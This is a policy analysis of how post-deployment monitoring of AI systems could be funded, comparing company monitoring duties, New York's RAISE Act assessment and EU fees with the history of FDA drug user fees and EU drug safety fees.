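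Still, the duty seems to get companies to study questions they otherwise wouldn't. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* looked at drugs for which the FDA had neither ordered new clinical studies nor agreed on any with the manufacturer. The manufacturers ran many trials of these drugs, but over 60% were for new uses, which could bring in new customers, and only 12% dealt exclusively with the use first approved. The FDA may have ordered no studies of these drugs because it had fewer doubts about them, so the comparison is imperfect.

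Enforcement was weak for a long time. Woloshin and colleagues knew of no fines in the ten years after Congress authorized them, and Mezher searched warning letters issued since 2012 and found one such letter. Woloshin and colleagues did credit the agency with setting deadlines, clearing much of its old backlog and creating a public database of open studies.

AI monitoring should be easier in one respect, because the data comes from ordinary use and nobody has to recruit patients. But failure to monitor properly would be harder to spot. Each FDA study has a question, a due date and a public status, so outsiders can count the late ones. The AI Act requires continuous monitoring under a plan that the provider need not publish, so a company could follow a weak plan for years without missing a deadline.

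### How large a penalty would have to be

The enforcement needed can be estimated roughly from the earlier example, in which searching the logs left a company $500,000 worse off on average. If regulators caught one in twenty companies that failed to search, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to make searching the cheaper choice, and it would have to be higher still if the company also paid for the search. Doubling the chance of getting caught would halve the necessary fine.

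Even the threat of a large fine may not make a company search thoroughly for problems with its own system. The company decides which logs to sample and how unusual a result must be before anyone investigates, and a search that finds nothing looks much the same whether the system is safe or the method is poor. Outside auditors could check the method, but they too have a conflict of interest if the company pays them.

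The EU has given its AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, strong powers over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can inspect premises and demand access to a system. It can charge a company that resists an investigation up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, and it can reclaim the full cost of supervision if the company breaks the rules. But public money pays for the inspectors until they find a violation, and the fines go into the general EU budget. So even when companies are ordered to pay for their own monitoring, taxpayers still pay for checking that they do it.

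### Duplicated costs and missing comparisons

When each developer must monitor its own system, companies pay separately for similar work. Suppose 50 companies sell tools that screen job applications, and each spends $400,000 a year on staff, software and test cases before examining any decisions. Together they spend $20 million a year, much of it to solve the same problems. That $400,000 is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $400 million in annual sales but 20% for one with $2 million, which may be enough to drive the smaller company out of the market or into a sale to a larger rival.

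The EU's amendments are meant to reduce this burden. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, as long as they keep the required level of protection. These measures reduce paperwork but do much less to reduce the cost of finding qualified reviewers or obtaining correct answers to compare with the system's output.

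The voluntary template involves a similar trade-off. The amending law describes it as a way for each provider to fit monitoring to its own organisation, which should make compliance cheaper. But if one provider counts overridden doses per thousand prescriptions and another counts complaints per hospital, nobody can combine their records. Companies are unlikely to agree on a common format without outside pressure, since it would mainly benefit outsiders.

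Even if every company complied fully, problems that span several companies could be missed. The seller of the prescribing assistant could pool reports from its twelve hospitals, which is better than twelve pharmacists working alone. But the same model might also run a rival's product in other hospitals and a calculator for school nurses. Each provider would see a few odd doses among its own customers, and the model's developer could connect them only if all three providers passed their findings back. Even then, a fault shared by models from two developers would still be missed, because no single company has a duty to compare findings across developers.

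Exempting small companies altogether would spare them the fixed costs, but criminals could then simply move to the exempt services.

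## Levies on AI developers to fund a public monitor

A levy can fund comparisons that no single company has a duty to make. Because developers must pay it, the monitor can publish all its findings without losing income.

In the earlier example, a legislature could order each of the ten developers to pay $40 million towards the best budget of $400 million. But the developers would have good reason to lobby for the $100 million that a voluntary club would spend, because the smaller budget would leave each of them $10 million better off.

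### New York's assessment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a levy that state law calls an assessment. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to register the largest AI developers and receive their reports of serious incidents. The amended text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page requires the department to charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for the expense of administering the Act, including "all direct and indirect costs". A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share.

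"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. It also sets no budget, formula or cap, though it allows the office to adopt regulations. A company therefore cannot tell from the statute whether to expect a bill for $50,000 or $5 million.

The office hired its first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 1 January as the deadline for large developers to register. So the state has been spending money on the office since before any developer had to pay for it. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which will let outsiders see who shares its cost.

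The Act only loosely restricts how the levy can be spent. The department can charge no more than it costs to administer the Act, which should stop the state from using the money for unrelated spending such as road repairs. But the Act does not create a separate fund, and "indirect costs" could include part of the department's rent, computers and lawyers. Companies cannot check these charges unless the department publishes detailed accounts.

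The levy also pays for narrower monitoring than the twelve hospitals need. The office will mostly review what developers send it, and developers must report only rare and extreme incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They would probably not have to report a prescribing assistant that confuses pounds with kilograms.

The penalty for not paying looks weak. After a hearing, the office can order a company to pay an amount equal to the assessments it owes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats this as recovery of the unpaid bill, not an extra fine. If that reading is right, a company that pays late owes no more than it did before. Failing to file a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $3 million for each repeat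 violation, but these are for offences such as failing to report an incident. The ban on operating in New York without paying is a more serious threat, if the state is willing to enforce it.

### How the department bills virtual-currency firms

The department has had to design a charge for a new industry before. It began licensing virtual-currency businesses in 2015, but until 2022 the law let it charge its running costs only to the companies it regulated as banks or insurers. Virtual-currency firms paid a $5,000 application fee, according to *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castañeda, 2023). Banks and insurers may well have covered some of the remaining cost of regulating them. The RAISE Act avoids this kind of subsidy by making AI developers liable for the department's charges from the start.

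In 2022 the legislature told the department to charge virtual-currency firms too, and the department adopted a formula in April 2023. Each firm's yearly bill has two main parts. The first covers continuing supervision, and the department divides this cost among firms by size. It sorts them into small, medium and large tiers by their number of transactions in New York, then again by the value of the currency they hold for customers. Each sorting covers half of the department's supervisory hours, with 5% of the total allotted to small firms, 15% to medium ones and 30% to large ones. Firms in the same tier pay the same amount. A firm that stores a lot of currency but seldom trades can be large on one measure and small on the other.

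The second part is each licensed firm's equal share of the department's remaining cost of regulating the industry. The department can also bill a single firm separately for the cost of investigating it.

Under *Section 102.3* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, the department sends four quarterly bills based on its estimated budget, then a fifth that corrects the total to match what it spent. A firm with a licence for any part of a quarter pays for the whole quarter. Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023) adds that the department reviews the boundaries between the tiers every year.

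Lawyers for the industry made several criticisms. Cabral and colleagues object that the formula treats size as a sign of complexity, although a large firm with a simple business may need little attention. The currency measure counts customers everywhere, so a firm with few customers in New York can be placed in the state's top tier. The head of the department also decides how much overhead to add to the hourly rate, which makes the bill hard for a new firm to predict. The department declined to create an appeals process, according to Perkins Coie's *NYDFS Implements Virtual Currency Assessments Rule* (2023), although firms can challenge a bill in court.

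These complaints would apply more strongly to AI. The virtual-currency law limits the charge to expenses "solely attributable" to regulating virtual-currency firms, in proportions the department considers "just and reasonable", but the RAISE Act's assessment clause contains neither phrase. Cabral and colleagues do accept that the formula gives the department a predictable income and may make it less reliant on fines. A regulator that depends on fines has a reason to look for violations that carry large penalties.

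### Who has to pay

"Large frontier developers" pay the assessment. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models owe nothing. That exempts the twelve hospitals and probably the software company that sells them the prescribing assistant. Developers that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents, but they don't pay the assessment.

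The computing test may miss some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

This doesn't exclude Anthropic, because the test applies to the company and a single qualifying model is enough. A developer that released four models at 6 × 10²⁵ operations and one at 2 × 10²⁶ would be liable because of the fifth. "Most" also means that some models may be above the threshold, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training such a model, even if it hasn't released anything.

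The Act counts the operations used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing model. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model qualifies. The Act does not settle how to count some other work, such as running an older model to produce training data for a new one.

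Kaplan's figures do change which models the office hears about. A developer can owe the levy because of one large model but have no duty to report incidents involving its other models, which may be just as capable and have more users. A rival that has never crossed the threshold pays nothing, even if it sells equally capable models. The Act covers only qualifying models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a company retired its only such model and trained nothing else on that scale, it could argue that it no longer had to pay.

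Each company that falls below the levy's computing threshold leaves the others with more to pay. If the threshold stays fixed as training methods improve, the levy could fall increasingly on the developers that train least efficiently, whose systems are not necessarily the ones that most need monitoring.

A New York bill introduced in October 2026, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would instead cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, explains that the threshold is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product and may therefore have little revenue. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what such a company could build, though the spending figure also depends on how the company's accountants classify salaries and rented computers.

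### Dividing the bill

In a hypothetical example, the office costs $20 million a year, and four developers with revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion must share the cost. The office could divide it in proportion to revenue, in equal shares, or by a mixture like the one the department uses for virtual-currency firms.

| Developer's revenue | Share by revenue | Equal share | Half equal, half by revenue |
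|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10m (0.02% of revenue) | $5m (0.01%) | $7.5m (0.015%) |
| $30 billion | $6m (0.02%) | $5m (0.017%) | $5.5m (0.018%) |
| $15 billion | $3m (0.02%) | $5m (0.033%) | $4m (0.027%) |
| $5 billion | $1m (0.02%) | $5m (0.1%) | $3m (0.06%) |

One argument for equal shares is that reading a small developer's reports may take as long as reading a large one's. But equal shares make crossing the revenue threshold much more expensive. If a fifth developer's revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million, its bill would go from nothing to $4 million, or 0.8% of its revenue. If the levy were divided in proportion to revenue, it would pay about $100,000.

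Revenue is also fairly easy to check, since audited accounts report it, but deciding which revenue to count is harder. If the office counts everything a company and its affiliates earn, a search company will pay for AI monitoring based partly on its advertising sales. If the office counts only revenue from AI, a company that sells a chatbot as part of an office software package can decide how much of the price to attribute to the chatbot.

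Charging by the **computing power** used in training would fit the Act's threshold. But training happens before release, while most of the work of monitoring after deployment comes from use. A developer that sold an enormous model to a few laboratories would pay more than a developer whose modest model was used by half a billion people. Outsiders would also struggle to check the figures. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

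The **number of users** is a closer measure of the monitoring needed, although a million people asking for recipes create less work than a thousand agents with access to company computers. Users are hard to count when they reach a model through someone else's product. The developer behind the prescribing assistant may see twelve hospital accounts and not know how many doctors use them.

Listed companies report capital spending in their accounts, but many developers rent their computers, so a levy on capital spending would fall largely on the cloud companies that own the data centres. It would also jump in any year when a company built a data centre, even if what the company's models did had not changed.

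Charging for each reported incident would be a serious mistake because it would give developers a reason to report fewer, even though it may seem fair for the companies with the most incidents to pay the most. Suppose the four developers report 100, 60, 30 and 10 incidents, so the $20 million comes to $100,000 per report and the first developer pays $10 million. If that developer halves its reports to 50, by searching less or by deciding that borderline cases don't count, the cost per report rises to about $133,000 and its own bill falls to $6.7 million. The other three pay $3.3 million more between them, although they have done nothing differently, and they now have a stronger reason to cut their own reports. If all four halve their reports, each pays the same as it did at the start, but the office learns of only half as many incidents.

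Billing a company for an investigation that its own report set off could have a similar effect. The department can charge individual virtual-currency firms in this way. The same power would be safer for AI if the office used it only where a developer had hidden an incident or broken the rules, and spread the cost of other investigations across the industry.

### Europe's fee and its cap

The EU has charged a comparable fee since 2023. Under Article 43 of its Digital Services Act, companies that own online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay the European Commission's costs of supervising those services. The Commission divides the costs mainly by number of users, and no company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. The money can be spent only on this supervision.

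The cap limits a company's fee relative to its profit, but it also exempts companies that make no profit. Meta, whose fee for 2023 was about €11 million, sued the Commission and complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had, and that other companies had to make up the difference.

Copying this cap for AI developers would exempt some of the most important ones. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable. Suppose that in the example the two larger developers make profits of $10 billion and $6 billion and the two smaller ones lose money. The office could then collect at most $5 million from the first and $3 million from the second, leaving it $12 million short. Raising the larger companies' shares would not help because both are already at the cap.

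A cap of 0.05% of revenue would work better. It would let the office collect up to $50 million from the four companies, while limiting the smallest one's bill to $2.5 million however the levy is divided. But any cap eventually stops the budget from growing, so a legislature that sets one also has to decide who will pay if the work costs more than expected.

TikTok sued as well, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set both companies' fees for 2023. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those individual fee decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a kind of legislation that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

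The companies did not get their money back straight away because the court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could redo them properly. The Commission called this a purely formal correction and emphasised that the court had found nothing wrong with the principle of the fee or the amounts. It said it would adopt a delegated act and then new fee decisions.

The ruling is not binding in New York, but the same weakness exists there. The RAISE Act doesn't specify the base of the charge, though the office can set it by regulation. If the office chose a formula and sent out bills without making a regulation, a developer with a large share could challenge the process in court. It would be easier to settle the formula before the first bill than after it.

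### Who finally bears the cost

Developers send the payment, but their customers may end up covering part of it through higher prices. How much depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to a change in price. Suppose a levy costs developers an amount t for each unit they sell, and they raise the price by Δp. Let e_d be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Let e_s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers cut their output when they receive 1% less. Sellers now keep t − Δp less per unit than before. Sales and output fall by the same amount when

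e_d × Δp = e_s × (t − Δp)

so the share of the levy that customers pay is

Δp / t = e_s / (e_s + e_d).

Customers' share of a levy is e_s / (e_s + e_d), where e_s is the price elasticity of supply and e_d is the absolute value of the price elasticity of demand. If e_s is 3 and e_d is 1, customers pay 75% of the levy. If they can easily switch to a free model, e_d might also be 3, and their share falls to 50%. The formula assumes many competing sellers. A monopolist with a constant cost per unit and a straight-line demand curve passes on half the levy, and with some other demand curves it would raise the price by more than the levy.

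In the example, a levy of 0.02% on a $20 monthly subscription comes to 0.4 cents, of which the customer would pay 0.3 cents.

A fixed charge, by contrast, does not directly change which price is most profitable. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $100 million if it charges $20 and $98 million if it charges $21. After a fixed levy of $5 million, those profits become $95 million and $93 million, so $20 is still the better price. In the short run, the owners bear the whole charge. Over several years, some of it may reach customers, because a fixed charge can drive out small companies or discourage new ones, leaving the remaining companies with less competition to hold their prices down.

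Shares based on revenue fall between the two. An extra $1 billion of sales would raise the largest developer's bill by about $100,000, or the smallest developer's by about $190,000. The other developers would together pay that much less, because the office still needs only $20 million however much the industry sells.

A levy can fund monitoring of the whole industry, but it cannot replace a duty on each developer to monitor its own systems. A duty makes a system that is expensive to monitor more expensive to sell. A levy has little effect on the price, and a developer can't reduce what it owes by making its products safer or easier to check.

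### Levies and general taxes on AI

Many proposals to tax AI have little to do with monitoring. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists 34 options without recommending any particular one. Ten are taxes on data centres, paid by their operators, owners, investors or cloud providers. Two are taxes on chips, three on data, and ten on AI companies and products. Another four would make employers pay for automation, for example through a tax on layoffs, and the last five would change general taxes, for example by raising taxes on capital gains.

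Proposed AI taxes have different purposes. One is to replace lost revenue, since about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour and governments could lose a great deal if AI replaced many workers. Ramzanali also discusses using taxes to discourage layoffs, limit the power of large companies and make data centres pay for the costs they impose on nearby communities.

Some of these taxes, such as those on AI revenue and on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), have the same base as a possible safety levy. The government would set a levy by dividing the cost of the monitor among the developers, whereas it sets a tax by choosing a rate and keeps whatever comes in. A 1% tax on the revenue of the four developers would raise $1 billion, fifty times the cost of the $20 million office, and the office would have no special claim on any of it.

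A legislature could reserve 2% of such a tax for monitoring, which would give the office the same income as the levy, but that income would rise and fall with AI sales. A slump could leave the office short of money just as struggling companies cut their own safety teams. A levy based on cost avoids this as long as enough companies remain to pay it.

The distinction also matters politically. A developer may accept paying $1 million a year for an office that investigates its rivals' failures as well as its own, but fight a tax fifty times larger. If legislators combine the levy with the tax, funding for the monitor will be delayed until they settle the argument about jobs and fair shares.

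### Innovation, relocation and duplication

The larger the monitor's budget, the stronger the critics' argument that a levy takes money from research. In the example, the smallest developer has $5 billion in revenue and would owe only $1 million, enough to pay for a few experienced engineers. If the monitor cost $400 million, the same company would owe $20 million, enough to affect its hiring.

A levy's design can do more harm than its size. A charge on computing power would make each large experiment more expensive, and a sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A developer would not keep a major model under the threshold just to save $1 million, but it might if that also avoided the Act's other duties, especially if it could reach the same capability with slightly less computing.

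The risk that developers will relocate is a weak objection to New York's levy, because the Act covers models deployed or operated in New York even if they were trained in Texas. A company could avoid the levy only by withdrawing its qualifying models from the state. If the developer with $5 billion in revenue makes 5% of its sales in New York, it would give up $250 million to avoid a $1 million bill. Smaller states have less leverage. A company might well stop selling in a state that provided only a few million dollars in sales and charged it an equal share of a large office's costs.

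The objection about **duplication** is much stronger. California's similar law took effect in January 2026 and one in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The New York and California laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. However, companies must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the result as another separate state standard for companies to follow.

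If three states each charged developers for a $20 million office, the four companies in the example would pay $60 million, largely for three teams to read the same documents. If all fifty states did so, the companies would pay $1 billion, or 1% of their revenue, and the objection about innovation would have some merit. A second office might occasionally notice something the first missed, but adding staff to one office would be cheaper.

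States could avoid most of this by sharing the work. One office could read the common documents, and the others could pay it a share of the cost. Each state would still investigate harm to its own residents. The RAISE Act goes a short way in this direction by letting New York's office accept reports under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, as long as the developer sends New York a copy. The Act doesn't reduce the assessment for developers that use this option, but if the option saved the office work, the total cost shared among developers would fall.

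The Trump administration would rather remove the state laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state rules would hold back American innovation. Replacing the state offices with one national monitor would answer the objection about duplication. Removing them without a replacement would too, but New York's office would lose its income and powers, and nobody would be required to pay for the comparisons it might have made.

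## What drug-company fees did for drug safety monitoring

A levy can pay only for the work the law allows, and the US record shows how much this matters. Since 1992, the United States has charged drug companies to help fund the FDA. US law calls these charges "user fees", but "industry fees" is clearer because companies pay them, not patients. For the first ten years, the law did not let the FDA spend the money on monitoring drugs already on sale.

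### Money for reviews only

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay $327 million over five years, and the FDA agreed to speed up its reviews by hiring more reviewers and meeting deadlines. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and on 90% of applications for especially promising drugs within six. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate new targets.

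The law limited the fees to supporting "the process for the review of human drug applications" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, 2017). That wording excluded safety work after approval until Congress loosened it in later renewals (Congressional Research Service, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*).

The bargain sped up reviews. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

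The fees also affected work they did not pay for. To stop Congress from replacing tax money with fees, the law let the FDA collect them only if its tax-funded spending on reviews kept up with inflation. Safety monitoring had no such protection. Suppose an agency spends $50 million of tax money on reviews and $50 million on other work, and its costs rise by 5% a year while its appropriation rises by 2%. After five years it has $110 million and must spend $64 million on reviews, which leaves $46 million for other work that now costs $64 million. The whole appropriation has lost about 14% of its purchasing power, but the part for other work has lost 27%.

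Gardiner Harris reported in the *New York Times* in December 2004 that new-drug reviews took 53% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre in 1992 and 79% in 2003. Adding fee money to reviews would raise their share even without any cuts to safety work. But the auditor found that the FDA had reduced staff in its other activities, partly because it had to cover pay rises that Congress had not funded.

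By 2002 critics were arguing that faster reviews compromised safety, pointing to drugs that companies had recalled soon after approval. *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Vogt and Randall, 2002) describes that year's renewal as partly a response to this criticism. The renewal let the FDA spend fees on collecting and reviewing safety information, and the agency planned to use about $71 million this way over five years, or roughly 6% of the expected fees. But it could spend the money only on drugs approved after 1 October 2002, and only for up to three years after approval.

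### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, was one of those older drugs. In 2000 a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis found that 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

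The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the label did not carry the new heart information until April 2002, after long negotiations between the agency and Merck. The company withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, when another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo. Merck had run that trial to test a new use for Vioxx, preventing growths in the colon.

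David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the increase in risk seen in trials to the number of people who took the drug, so the estimate depends on how well the trial patients represented ordinary users.

The same team had studied the records of 1.4 million painkiller users at Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that runs its own hospitals. The records ended in 2001, but the team first presented its results in August 2004, a month before the withdrawal. More money for analysis might have shortened that delay, but not the argument over the label, because the FDA had no clear power to order a change.

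### What Congress changed in 2007

After the withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the US government on health, to examine the whole drug safety system. In *The Future of Drug Safety*, published in September 2006, the institute found that the FDA had too little money and staff for safety work, and that its powers over drugs already on sale were unclear and too weak. The institute recommended a substantial increase in funding, preferably from general taxation. If Congress kept relying on fees, the institute wanted it to loosen the restrictions on spending them and add safety goals to the targets for review speed.

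Congress followed some of this advice in the 2007 renewal. It removed the three-year limit and let the FDA use fees to monitor older drugs. The agency had already proposed about $29 million a year in new fee money for safety, and Congress added another $225 million over five years. The total was about $74 million a year, more than the FDA had planned to spend on safety in the previous five years combined.

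The same law extended the FDA's power to order studies and let it order label changes. It also told the agency to build a system for searching medical records, which became the Sentinel network. Because Congress expanded the agency's funding and powers together, it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the fees. Even with the new powers, companies finished many of the studies late or not at all.

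### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether the FDA made worse decisions when it was short of time. They found approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline, and compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
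|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3–27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2–20.5 |
| Company stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5–7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 is a large effect. If companies withdrew 2 in 100 of the other drugs, they would withdraw about 10 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is based on only a few drugs, and the interval ranges from a slight increase in the odds to a 28-fold increase.

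With so few cases, a few data errors can greatly affect the results. FDA officials replied that the researchers had used wrong dates for some drugs, and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction with revised figures but stood by their conclusion. The odds ratios in the table are from the original analysis. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

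The difficulty of some applications may explain part of the pattern, but not all of it. Difficult applications take longer, and difficult drugs may be riskier, but in that case drugs approved after their deadlines should have done at least as badly, and they did not.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) compared the benefits and harms of the fee laws. It estimated that getting drugs to market sooner had produced benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons.

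The economists estimated the benefit to patients and drug companies at $14 billion to $31 billion, then converted it into years of life at $100,000 per year. The resulting figure therefore includes company profits and is not a count of lives saved.

The limit on the losses may also be too low. Graham told the Senate in 2004 that 30–40% of the people Vioxx had harmed had probably died. If 30% of 88,000 people died and each lost more than about two years of life, the losses from Vioxx alone would exceed 56,000 years. But without the fee law, the FDA might well have approved Vioxx anyway, just later, in which case the law is responsible for only part of the harm.

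The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. Carpenter and his colleagues compared drugs approved under the same fee laws, while Philipson and his colleagues compared outcomes with and without those laws. Suppose the fees bring 100 drugs to market a year early, and each early arrival saves 2,000 years of life. Twenty of the approvals are rushed, and the resulting mistakes lose 2,500 years of life per drug. The law still saves 150,000 years of life on balance, but the FDA could have saved more by spending a few extra weeks reviewing those twenty drugs.

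The wider safety record is inconclusive. Congress's auditor found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved in 1985–1992 and 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. None of these studies measured how much harm the FDA could have prevented by spending more of the fees on monitoring.

### The payer at the negotiating table

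The fees have become too large for the FDA to do without. The FDA reports that in fiscal 2025 it collected $1.458 billion from drug companies under this law and spent $1.360 billion. The money helped pay for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

These fees provided 52% of the money for the FDA's human drugs programme in fiscal 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's report on that year's renewal, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. By fiscal 2016, industry fees of all kinds, including newer ones on generic drugs, provided 65%. The share has stayed at about two-thirds in recent years.

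The law's expiry date gives the companies leverage. The FDA's authority to collect the fees ends in September 2027 unless Congress renews it, according to the agency's *PDUFA VIII* page. At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA had $414 million in unspent fees, enough for about 16 weeks at that year's rate of spending. Congress could avoid this pressure by making the programme permanent. Many of the FDA's other fee programmes already are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*.

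Companies also have far more contact with the negotiators than patients do. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that the latest agreement took 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups were consulted separately, in a series of meetings. In April they asked about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to FDA minutes (2026). Their seventh meeting, in May, was scheduled for half an hour, and officials used it to confirm that the talks with industry were over (FDA, 2026).

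Drug companies can gain better terms by negotiating with the FDA. In one case, the agency had wanted to charge them $10 million for running a drug's first human trials abroad. By April the plan was instead to cut fees by $2 million for companies that ran such trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The terms were not yet final, and the dispute was about industrial policy, not safety.

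The FDA published the proposed agreement on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the proposal includes a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline, which could relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter and his colleagues considered harmful.

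### Europe's fees for safety monitoring

The EU charges drug companies specifically for safety monitoring. *Regulation (EU) No 658/2014* created these fees to pay for new tasks that lawmakers had given the European Medicines Agency, which coordinates drug regulation across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* replaced that regulation in January 2025 and raised the fees.

| Task | Fee in the 2014 law | Fee in the 2024 law |
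|---|---|---|
| Running the side-effect database and checking medical literature | €67 per unit a year | €230 per unit a year |
| Assessing a regular safety report | €19,500 | €34,100 |
| Assessing a required safety study | €43,000 | About €105,000 |
| Reviewing drugs after a safety concern | About €119,300–€295,400 | €219,900–€511,600 |

The yearly fee now also pays for analysing health data from across the EU. It applies only to medicines that national authorities have approved. Companies whose medicines have EU-wide approval pay a larger general fee that covers monitoring, usually €232,400 a year for each medicine.

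A "unit" is one combination of product name, company, country, active substance and form. A company that sells a drug as tablets and syrup in ten countries has 20 units and owes €4,600 a year. A small or medium-sized company gets 40% off and would pay €2,760. A company with fewer than ten employees and low turnover pays nothing. The fee for generic drugs is 25% lower because regulators already know their risks well.

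The companies whose drugs are being assessed pay the other fees. If two companies sell the same substance, and one has 30 units and the other 10, the first pays €25,575 of the €34,100 fee for a safety report and the second pays €8,525. If the second company is small, it pays €5,115 instead.

National authorities do much of the assessment, and the agency pays them €17,300 of the fee for each report. Under the 2014 law, they were paid less when a small company received a discount. The 2024 law generally protects their pay from these discounts. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), the agency paid national authorities €14.6 million for this work in 2025. That is enough for 843 reports at the standard rate.

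The European Medicines Agency's *Budget 2026* (2025) shows that the old safety fees raised €32.9 million in 2024. About two-thirds came from regular reports and most of the rest from the yearly fee. Safety studies and reviews of safety concerns together brought in less than 2%, so the agency had little to gain financially from raising a safety concern and could keep working in a year when few arose.

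The European Medicines Agency depends on industry fees even more than the FDA does. Fees make up 91% of its 2026 budget (€563 million of €616 million). But EU lawmakers set the amounts based on the estimated cost of the work, and the fees do not expire every five years as the FDA's do, so companies do not get a regular chance to ask for faster reviews in return for keeping the agency open. The European Commission can adjust the fees when costs or prices change, unless the European Parliament or national governments object.

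These accounts show that a fee can give safety monitoring a steady income, but they don't measure whether the monitoring made medicines safer.

### Designing a levy with this in mind

The American restrictions tied fee spending to a drug's age and stage of approval, neither of which determined how dangerous it was. A legislature that created an AI levy could make the same mistake by reserving the money for new models or for processing developers' reports. If an older model still runs the prescribing assistant in the twelve hospitals, the monitor should be able to spend the levy on investigating it. The law should also protect the monitor's tax funding as a whole, because if it protects only one activity, the others will absorb every shortfall.

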